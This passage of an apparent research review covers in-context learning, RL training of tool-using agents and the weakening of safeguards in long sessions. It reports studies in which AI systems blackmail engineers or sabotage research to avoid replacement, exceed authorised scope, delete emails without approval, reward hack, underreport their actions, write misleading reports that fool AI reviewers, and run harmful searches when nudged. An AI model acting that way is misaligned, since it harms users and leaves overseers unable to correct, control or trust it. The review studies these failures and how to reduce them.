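Xie and colleagues proved that the weights on possible tasks settle on the right one as examples accumulate, if each example reveals more about the task than the abrupt jump between examples obscures. The proof also assumes that the right task was among those in training. To test the theory, they invented a small artificial language with five concepts, each a different set of rules for how words follow one another, and generated 1,000 training documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, then completed prompts containing up to 64 examples. In one version of the test, with 64 examples, a 4-layer transformer got 60 per cent right and a 16-layer one got 85 per cent.

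When the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples didn't help because there was nothing to infer. The model also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. On this evidence, in-context learning looks more like recognising a familiar task than learning a new one.

The mix of documents matters in other ways. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. But in some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared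 three times, so the model could look up its label in the context.

The test used two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random and four examples of each, so labels learned in training were no help. Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. They also did better when a character could have several labels, as long as it kept the same one within a sequence. Ordinary writing has all these properties. A rare surname may occur 40 times in one article and nowhere else for a thousand pages, and "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout a page.

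Most models that improved at learning from context got worse at recalling the labels stored in their weights. Models had both abilities when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages come close to this pattern. Models trained on this distribution stored the common characters in their weights and could still learn new ones from context.

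The two studies had different results on architecture. Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks, an older design, to learn in context at all. In Xie and colleagues' test, a recurrent network beat every transformer, perhaps because its structure resembles that of their artificial language. Both studies found that whether a transformer learned in context depended on its training data.

### A rule for unfamiliar tasks

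Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that models can do more than choose among tasks from their training, which makes their behavior in deployment harder to predict. The researchers used linear regression, the problem of working out from examples how an output depends on some inputs, because it allows an exact comparison between choosing a known task and working out a new one.

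A version with a single input shows the difference. Suppose that training contained only two tasks, y = x and y = −x, equally often, with random noise of variance 0.25 added to y. The model now sees the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which suggest a slope of one half. Bayes' rule gives each known slope a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared errors, divided by twice the noise variance:

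slope 1: squared errors 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, weight e^(−2.5)

slope −1: squared errors 2.25 + 9 = 11.25, weight e^(−22.5)

The odds in favour of slope 1 are e^20, or about 485 million to 1, so the model answers 1. No slope between 1 and −1 was ever a candidate. Ridge regression instead fits a line to the points, with a penalty that pulls the slope slightly towards zero. With a penalty of 0.25, it gives

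slope = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 2.5 ÷ 5.25 ≈ 0.48

At x = 3, a model that chooses between the known tasks y = x and y = −x predicts 3, while ridge regression predicts about 1.4. Both methods follow from Bayes' rule, but ridge regression assumes before the first example that any slope is possible and that slopes near zero are the most likely. If all future tasks are y = x or y = −x, choosing between those two is the better method and also gets the lower training loss.

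Raventós and colleagues gave their tasks eight inputs and showed the model up to 16 examples. They varied the number of distinct tasks in pretraining and kept the total number of sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved as if it were choosing from a list of its pretraining tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more sequences per task made the model behave more as if it were choosing from the list. Above the threshold, more sequences per task made it behave more like ridge regression, although choosing from the list would have given a lower training loss.

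Doubling the number of inputs only about doubled the threshold, while the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. So a limited set of training tasks can produce a skill that works far outside that set. This supports the skill step, because the method for learning new tasks came from training. It is also a small, measured case of the far-reaching abilities that Soares predicts.

### Why the general rule can fade

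It is odd that training should produce ridge regression at all when choosing from the list scores better on the training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A list of 10,000 tasks takes far more information to describe than one short formula, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The list fits better, however, and the evidence for it grows with training. Their formula for the odds is, in outline:

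log odds of the list against the rule = (training steps)^(1−α) × the list's advantage in fit − the list's extra complexity

α is a number between 0 and 1, so each step adds less evidence than the one before. Early in training, complexity matters more than evidence, and the model uses the general rule. Later it may switch to the list and lose its ability to handle new tasks. Chan and colleagues had already noticed this tendency in some of their models. With only three adjustable numbers, the formula closely matched the behaviour of transformers on regression and two other kinds of task. It also implies that larger networks, which are less constrained by complexity, should switch to the list sooner, and wider networks did memorise more.

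Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are very many tasks. Even then, Wurgaft's group saw a slow drift towards the list, and concluded that extra tasks mostly postpone the change, perhaps for so long that it never matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a true threshold, above which a model never turns to its list. The details of the data can also keep the in-context strategy from fading. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), it persisted when the researchers matched the examples in the context to the item the model had to classify.

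In the newest account, the general rule and the memorised list of tasks are two stages of the same learning process. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, which is simple enough that they could calculate what it learns and in what order. It first learns the average of the training tasks, then a general rule close to ridge regression, then finer details that pull its answers towards the nearest known task. These details come from irregularities in how a limited set of tasks is scattered, so a more regular set should delay memorisation.

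A simple network trained on only four symmetrically placed tasks learned the general rule and had not begun to memorise the tasks after a billion training samples. Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks. The transformers trained on ordinary random sets eventually memorised the tasks, while those trained on a set with the main irregularities removed kept the general rule to the end of the run. This suggests that the arrangement of the training tasks can matter more than their number.

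These experiments used small networks and tasks that a researcher can count. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks, so nobody can check how far a commercial model is from such a threshold. Still, the experiments show that how a model learns from context can depend on features of the data, and on the length of training, that no developer chose with this skill in mind.

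### Bad patterns in the context

Pretraining determines how a model learns from its context and what it assumes before the first example, but what it learns after that depends on the context. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and a good predictor continues a bad text as readily as a good one. Suppose the online shop's program already contains ten functions that write customers' card numbers to a log file. Pretraining rewards matching the surrounding code, so the agent has some tendency to write an eleventh. Post-training works against this, but on the Bayesian account it may do so only by giving the bad pattern a low starting weight, which enough examples can overcome.

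In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model. They filled its context with up to 128 yes-or-no questions, each answered as a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist would answer, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The probability rose slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. A simplified calculation shows why. If the persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, its probability is 3 per cent after five examples, 51 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after fifteen. In the real model, later examples counted for less than earlier ones, and the researchers' formula allowed for this. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's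 behaviour.

Language models follow Bayes' rule closely but not exactly. Someone who follows the rule and gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads should expect their estimate after the next toss to be 60 per cent on average. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert judgement, cites other researchers' evidence that these models break this requirement. Xie and colleagues found that changing the order of the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. I would use the Bayesian account to predict roughly how examples add up, not to describe what happens inside the model.

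A bad pattern in the context does more damage if it spreads to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports into the context, then asked 64 general questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned replies 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers than when it appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent in the main test. The gap was about as large on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime. When asked about isolation after a move abroad, the model recommended that the user cut off their social support.

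An explicit request to continue in the same style had a still larger effect. With documents of reckless financial advice, it raised the rate of misaligned replies from zero to 68 per cent, while the same kind of request with safe advice produced none. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight bad examples and weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. If the model were simply accumulating evidence from the examples, the effect would not be expected to weaken.

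Bayesian reasoning may also explain the spread, if the model infers a kind of author as well as a kind of task. Reckless financial advice is evidence of a reckless adviser, who would probably give bad advice about loneliness too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests a version of this idea for fine-tuning, where training on bad examples from one domain can make a model misbehave in others. Four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and these directions existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. That experiment changed the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about examples in a context. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following could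 also explain their results.

Unintentional errors can have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved spatial puzzles with and without earlier wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1, success on a fresh attempt barely predicted success after two wrong answers (a correlation of 0.13). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier, at 0.52, but earlier wrong answers can mislead even models that start out confident. An agent's context is full of its own earlier work, so an early error can become an example for later steps.

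In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 scenarios, each beginning with three harmful steps already taken. In one, a student has joined a chat that offers leaked exam papers, paid for a packet and studied from it. The model then had to choose from two safe actions, such as telling the instructor, and two harmful ones, such as sharing the answers with friends. Under neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful action. When one added sentence told them to act consistently with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful action in 91 to 98 per cent of cases.

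The sentence alone did not cause the jump. After three safe steps, 16 of the 17 models tested chose a harmful action no more than 7 per cent of the time, even with the sentence included. But the sentence was an order, and the researcher had switched off the models' reasoning where the provider allowed it, so the jump may reflect obedience more than learning from examples. In the neutral condition, which is more informative about learning, three bad steps in the context were not enough to make these four models take a fourth bad step, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful action 76 per cent of the time with no prompting. All of these models learned to continue text, so the ones that stopped probably learned to do so in post-training.

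Post-training can also teach a model to treat text differently depending on its source. When Liu and colleagues told xAI's Grok 4.1 to continue a pattern of reckless financial advice, 35 per cent of its replies were misaligned if the advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but fewer than 2 per cent were if a tool had returned it. Gemini continued the pattern in both cases. When a system message, which takes priority over the user's messages, marked the advice as untrusted evidence, Gemini's misaligned replies fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to none out of 105 in each of four tests. The bad examples were still in the context, and the model could still use the information in them.

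## Trained and intended dispositions in reinforcement learning on tool use

Most of the text in an agent's context comes from tools, and post-training largely determines how the model reacts to it. The disposition step is the claim that this training instils the habits developers intended. Reinforcement learning makes this claim harder to defend because the model learns only from the score, so whatever developers want has to be reflected in the score or in some other part of the training.

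### How a model learns to search

*Search-R1* (2025), by Jin, Zeng and colleagues, is a simple public example of the training loop. It gave small open models from the Qwen family factual questions and a search engine covering a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model writes out its reasoning and, when it lacks a fact, puts a query between two markers. The software around the model then stops it, runs the search and adds three passages to the context. The model continues until it answers or runs out of permitted actions. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise.

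Next comes the update. In the basic form of the method, called a policy gradient, each attempt changes the weights as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × Σₜ mₜ × A × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse the attempt scored than expected. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. Training therefore makes everything the model wrote more likely in similar circumstances if the attempt scored better than expected, and less likely if it scored worse.

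Suppose the model tries a question four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Nobody has to identify which search helped, because over thousands of questions useful queries appear more often in successful attempts, and their probability rises. Jin and colleagues used two refinements of this method, PPO and GRPO, which limit how much a single update can change the model and penalise drift from the starting model.

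Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with and without a mask, which keeps the model from being trained to predict retrieved passages. Its average score across seven sets of questions was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. *R-Search* (2025) explains that retrieved passages are not the model's own behaviour, so training on them adds noise and pulls the update away from its purpose. Its system does train on the evidence that the model writes down after reading the passages. Even with the mask, the passages affect what the model learns, because they are in its context when it produces its next words. The update therefore adjusts how the model reacts to retrieved text without teaching it to reproduce that text.

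The model learned a skill that extends beyond its training questions, since it trained on two of the seven question sets and improved on all seven. A Qwen model of the same size that received retrieved passages but none of this training scored 0.304. The trained model also searched more often as training went on, although the reward had no term for searching.

### Habits that the score ignores

The same formula shows what happens to a habit that developers care about but don't score. Suppose an agent checks with its user in half of its attempts and succeeds 55 per cent of the time whether or not it checks. The average advantage is then zero in both cases, so the habit stays roughly as earlier training left it, apart from chance. If the agent instead succeeds in 50 per cent of the attempts in which it checks and 60 per cent of the others, the average advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, and training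 gradually removes the checking.

Developers of commercial agents score more than the outcome of a task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the model inside its own programming tool. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to match its customers' most common requests. The training ran in the same harness as the product, and a copy of Cursor's production system supplied the tools. On the company's own test, drawn from its engineers' real sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

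Training in the product's own harness should help with dispositions too. If Pope is right that training mainly affects behaviour in similar situations, an agent trained in conditions like those of its deployment will less often have to extend a habit to an unfamiliar case.

Cursor's main reward covered whether the code was correct, how succinct it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. The company added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also charged for effort, with the formula

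penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2, while three more units on top of 99 cost only 0.3. This makes the model quick on easy requests and lets it work longer on hard ones. The count includes the text that tools return, so an agent trained this way pays for reading. In the laboratory, it would pay to read page 61 of the manual, and would get that cost back only if the page improved the rest of its score.

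During training, Cursor's researchers noticed unintended habits. The model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used the terminal in place of all its other tools. The effort penalty may have caused the first habit, because if reasoning tokens are penalized more than code tokens, a model can reduce its penalty by reasoning in the comments. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits as they appeared. This gives the disposition step some support, since the developers corrected the model before release, but both habits were easy to spot in the output.

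Cursor also trained Composer 2 to summarise its own work when its context fills up, giving the summaries the same final reward as the rest of the attempt. Training discourages summaries that omit something the task needs, because they make failure more likely. But omitting an instruction to stay out of the online shop's payments folder doesn't lower the reward unless some part of the reward depends on that instruction.

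GRPO normally divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, so a trivial difference in style can move the model as strongly as the difference between success and failure. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed, but one loses 0.01 for an untidy comment. After the division, its advantage is −1.73. If only one of the four attempts solves the task, the successful attempt's advantage is +1.73. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

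### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not want. Unlike the ignored habits above, training strengthens it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes tests that measure this tendency with problems a model can pass only by cheating. The researchers altered programming problems to require an impossible running speed or an impossibly short program. A third problem, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, demands a level of accuracy that no legitimate program could reach, so a model may train its program on the test answers to pass.

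An agent that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly in other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues list a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, on reward hacking in Anthropic's production training, among the evidence for this. If reward hacking spreads as the effects of fine-tuning on bad examples do, by strengthening a harmful persona, then rewarding an agent for tampering with a test would shape what kind of assistant it is as well as teach it a trick for passing tests.

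This explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which OpenAI also mentions. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour is evidence of obedience and weaker evidence of the model's character. This limits the spread of the misbehaviour, but training still rewards the original behaviour.

Cheating is also hard to remove if the grader can be fooled. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that agents sometimes write accounts of their work that persuade reviewers they achieved things they did not. These accounts occasionally fooled even AI reviewers that had been explicitly told to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews, which the essay tentatively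 attributes to a general, learned tendency to play down problems. These are one user's observations, with no measured rate, but they suggest how a developer who relies on AI graders could reward a persuasive report instead of finished work. Similar problems can arise when companies train on live users' reactions, or when an agent learns from its own stored experience.

### Refusals after training on search

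Reinforcement learning on tools normally follows training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) examined whether models still refuse such requests afterwards. They used three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, which their makers had already trained as assistants. They then trained the models to answer factual questions by searching, with one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. This search training included no harmful requests.

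Afterwards they gave the models hundreds of harmful requests, had a language model grade the results, and converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. The refusals appeared to survive search training, since the scores before and after differed by less than one point, at about 92 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The trained Qwen model also extended its refusals to its use of search. When a user asked how to launder money, it declined and searched for the consequences of money laundering.

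Yang and colleagues then made the models search before they had a chance to refuse. They either put a search marker at the start of the model's reply or had the user ask the model to begin with a sentence about needing more information. The original assistant models more often turned the request into a safer query, while the search-trained models tended to search for what the user had asked and then search again. In the money-laundering case, the search-trained model sent three queries, each about a different step of the crime. The search-trained models' query safety scores were as much as 69.6 per cent lower than those of the original assistants. When the researchers began the reply with a refusal followed by a search marker, the search-trained models still ran harmful searches.

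The likely cause is the ordinary reward for answering factual questions, which favours queries that closely match the question because they tend to find the answer. The habit carried over to requests where the model should have changed the question or stopped. Across checkpoints saved during training, the safety of queries under the trigger fell as accuracy on factual questions rose.

The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal activity that controlled how harmful the queries were. For Qwen, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that controls refusal in words. A model can thus keep refusing in words while it loses the habit of avoiding harmful queries. This happened to the Llama model without any trigger. When it searched the web, it sent harmful queries in 57.1 per cent of cases, although its refusal score stayed high. A safety test of only the final answers would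 have missed this.

Yang and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a penalty to the reward for queries during which the model's internal activity moved in the harmful direction. Within 200 training steps, the searches were as safe as they had been originally, with no loss of accuracy and about 0.3 per cent more computation. Commercial developers would normally mix safety data into training and add filters around the finished model, so these figures don't measure the risk in commercial products. But the experiment shows that training on harmless tasks with an accurate score can weaken a model's safety habits in the skill it is learning.

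### From conversation to action

Developers train agents directly for good behaviour, but in Anthropic's Claude 4 that training fell short. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research to avoid being replaced, a kind of failure known as agentic misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude 4's failures of this kind mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were conversations without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but when the model had tools and faced a dilemma of its own, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

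Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test, and the rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. With examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits, so a developer who did this would make the test less useful for detecting misalignment while leaving most of the problem in place.

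Very different examples worked better. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant used no tools and took no action. About 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate of misaligned actions to about 1 per cent, as 85 million tokens of near-copies did, and also improved the audit results. The quality of the reasoning mattered, as the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

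A disposition learned in conversation can thus carry over to what an agent does with tools. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations helped, even though the model had no use for the tools. Varied training seems to make a habit less dependent on the setting where the model learned it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a possible reason why explanations help. A developer's demonstrations usually fit more than one principle. For example, a model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie could be favoring affordable things or American ones. The researchers first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first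 copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The laboratory agent's habit of asking before commands called "delete" is ambiguous in the same way, and training it on documents that explain the reason could lead it to ask before anything irreversible. Li and colleagues tested this approach on agentic misalignment. They trained models on documents about why an AI should accept its own replacement, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. Misaligned actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the model's reasoning, reduced them only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough of these conversations, fine-tuning alone matched the combined method in the second model, so the documents may matter less to a developer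 with plenty of data.

OpenAI's result points the other way. OpenAI trained one copy of a model, about the size of its 2025 model o4-mini, on 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI faces a choice and takes the good option. A second copy was trained on documents in which the AI takes the bad option, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the difference between the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly vanished, and on agentic tests, including the impossible coding tasks, all three did about equally well. In one of the conversational tests, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

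Much of the conflict comes from differences in the training that followed the documents. OpenAI left out all safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to matching the two combined. The documents also differed in content, since OpenAI's told stories about particular choices, while Anthropic's discussed principles at length. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent with documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs, followed only by general fine-tuning.

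The order of training may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues showed that their gains survived reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, which is a gentle test. OpenAI's copies had to retain their earlier lessons during training that rewarded only solved problems, and agents receive a great deal of that kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

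Jagadeesh and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in which 5 per cent of the data consisted of difficult conversations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The other 95 per cent was the usual mixture. Compared with a model trained on the usual mixture alone with the same amount of computation, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Deceptive tool use became less common, although the added conversations did not train for good behaviour with tools. In another run, the added data came only from health conversations, and the model still did less reward hacking when it wrote code.

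This is the best evidence for the disposition step, because the good behaviour had to develop while other rewards were also changing the same weights. However, it shows only a relative improvement. The score on the researchers' own test of the traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607 out of 1, which leaves plenty of room for an agent to behave badly. The evidence also comes from a developer testing its own method, as do Anthropic's results.

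### The release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's researchers had also seen the limits of such training. In an essay on alignment quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), Jakub Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge, because smarter machines work in surroundings ever less like their training and may fail to apply the values they learned there. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and Codex the following month (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the scope the user had authorised and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

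Staying within permissions and reporting shortcuts are both dispositions for using tools, and an outcome score can easily neglect them. An agent that goes beyond its permissions may finish more tasks, and an agent that reports every shortcut may receive lower marks from a grader. It is not publicly known whether this explains GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. But its developer, a leading one, wanted these habits, had ways to train and measure them, and still produced a newer model in which they were weaker. The developer found this out before release, which counts in favour of testing.

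Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reached a similar judgement about training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems in actual use, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Seven months earlier, Anthropic researchers had reported some of the best results described above.

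Lindsey notes that grading an agent's reasoning as well as its results is harder with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A grader can only reward or penalise what it can observe, so it has less to correct when a model silently decides to exceed its permissions. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity, the approach Yang and colleagues used to repair the harmful searches.

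The first half of the disposition step is well supported. Training gives agents definite habits about when to search, what to read and how to report, and these habits carry over to tasks outside the training. Whether they are the habits the developers intended, which is the second half of the step, depends on what the developers scored, what else they trained at the same time, and whether their tests could reveal a habit that nobody had thought to score.

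## Safeguards in long conversations and long agent runs

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

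A model's weights stay the same during a long session, and only its context changes. Such a session is therefore the simplest test of the carry-over step, the claim that trained habits continue to govern the model's behavior as its context grows.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56 per cent of multi-turn scenarios. For Opus 4.5, a later model, the figures were 98.6 and 86 per cent. The longer scenarios also test other things, such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions, so length explains only part of the gap. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after OpenAI's statement, estimated that the company's latest models were over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of long conversations, which OpenAI had chosen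 because they were likely to go wrong.

These figures don't show why safeguards weaken. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each would need a different repair.

### Early instructions in a growing context

A language model relates each new token to earlier text through attention, a calculation that divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens. As text piles up, an early instruction may get a smaller share. Suppose the instruction has 5,000 times the raw weight of an ordinary token:

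share = 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + number of other tokens)

The instruction's share is 83 per cent after 1,000 other tokens and 5 per cent after 100,000. If training had given the instruction a raw weight of 5 million instead, its share would still be 98 per cent after 100,000 tokens. Real models run many such calculations at once, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why dilution is possible but not inevitable. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites dilution as a possible explanation for earlier findings that models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

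*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in simulated conversations of 50 turns. The user gave one instruction about style or format in the first turn, and a second model checked whether each reply followed it. Across eleven models, average accuracy fell by 26 per cent from the first turn to the last. When the user replaced the instruction with a new one partway through, accuracy returned to its starting level and then declined faster than before.

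Over a long session, some models keep following instructions to do something but increasingly break instructions not to do something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents eight formatting rules before a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, yet it always included a required incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any length. Requirements may last longer because each reply containing the incident number adds a reminder to the context, while a reply without bullet points adds none. Whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way is untested.

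Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but other results suggest that the content of the added text matters more than its length. Gamage compared descriptions of extra tools with neutral text of similar length in two models, and the meaning of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 per cent of the effect.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested length more directly. They studied goal drift, in which an agent strays from its instructed goal, using a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had to pursue profit for a while before switching back to that goal. Failures to switch back were generally more common after longer profit phases. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, filling the same amount of context, most of the drift disappeared. Repeated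 filler may be unusually easy for a model to ignore, so the test weakens the dilution hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

Models can also break rules they can still recite. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, over six turns in which the user kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. When asked, the models restated the constraints with about 97 per cent accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of proposals that broke or stretched a constraint the model had just restated ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1 to 98.7 per cent. Most of these were stretches, but human raters also found outright violations in 36.6 per cent of the proposals written under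 pressure, against 7.7 per cent of those written in one go. Forgetting can't explain this, because the constraints were still available to the models, which followed the user's more recent requests instead.

Longer contexts do not always make a model more permissive. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, reports that GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5 to 40 per cent as the context grew, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 per cent.

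### Rules that summaries leave out

An instruction can also disappear from the context altogether, if the harness compacts a long session and the summary leaves it out.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. A scripted message then told it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary included the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 2 of those (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). Its disposition to wait for approval seems to have stayed fairly strong, but the rule was usually missing from its context.

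That agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on longer work. One task was to rebuild an existing program, with three rules against copying it, going online or wrapping the original. The harness asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints, but each summary built on the last, so losses accumulated. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

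The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so rules lost in summaries did not cause it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

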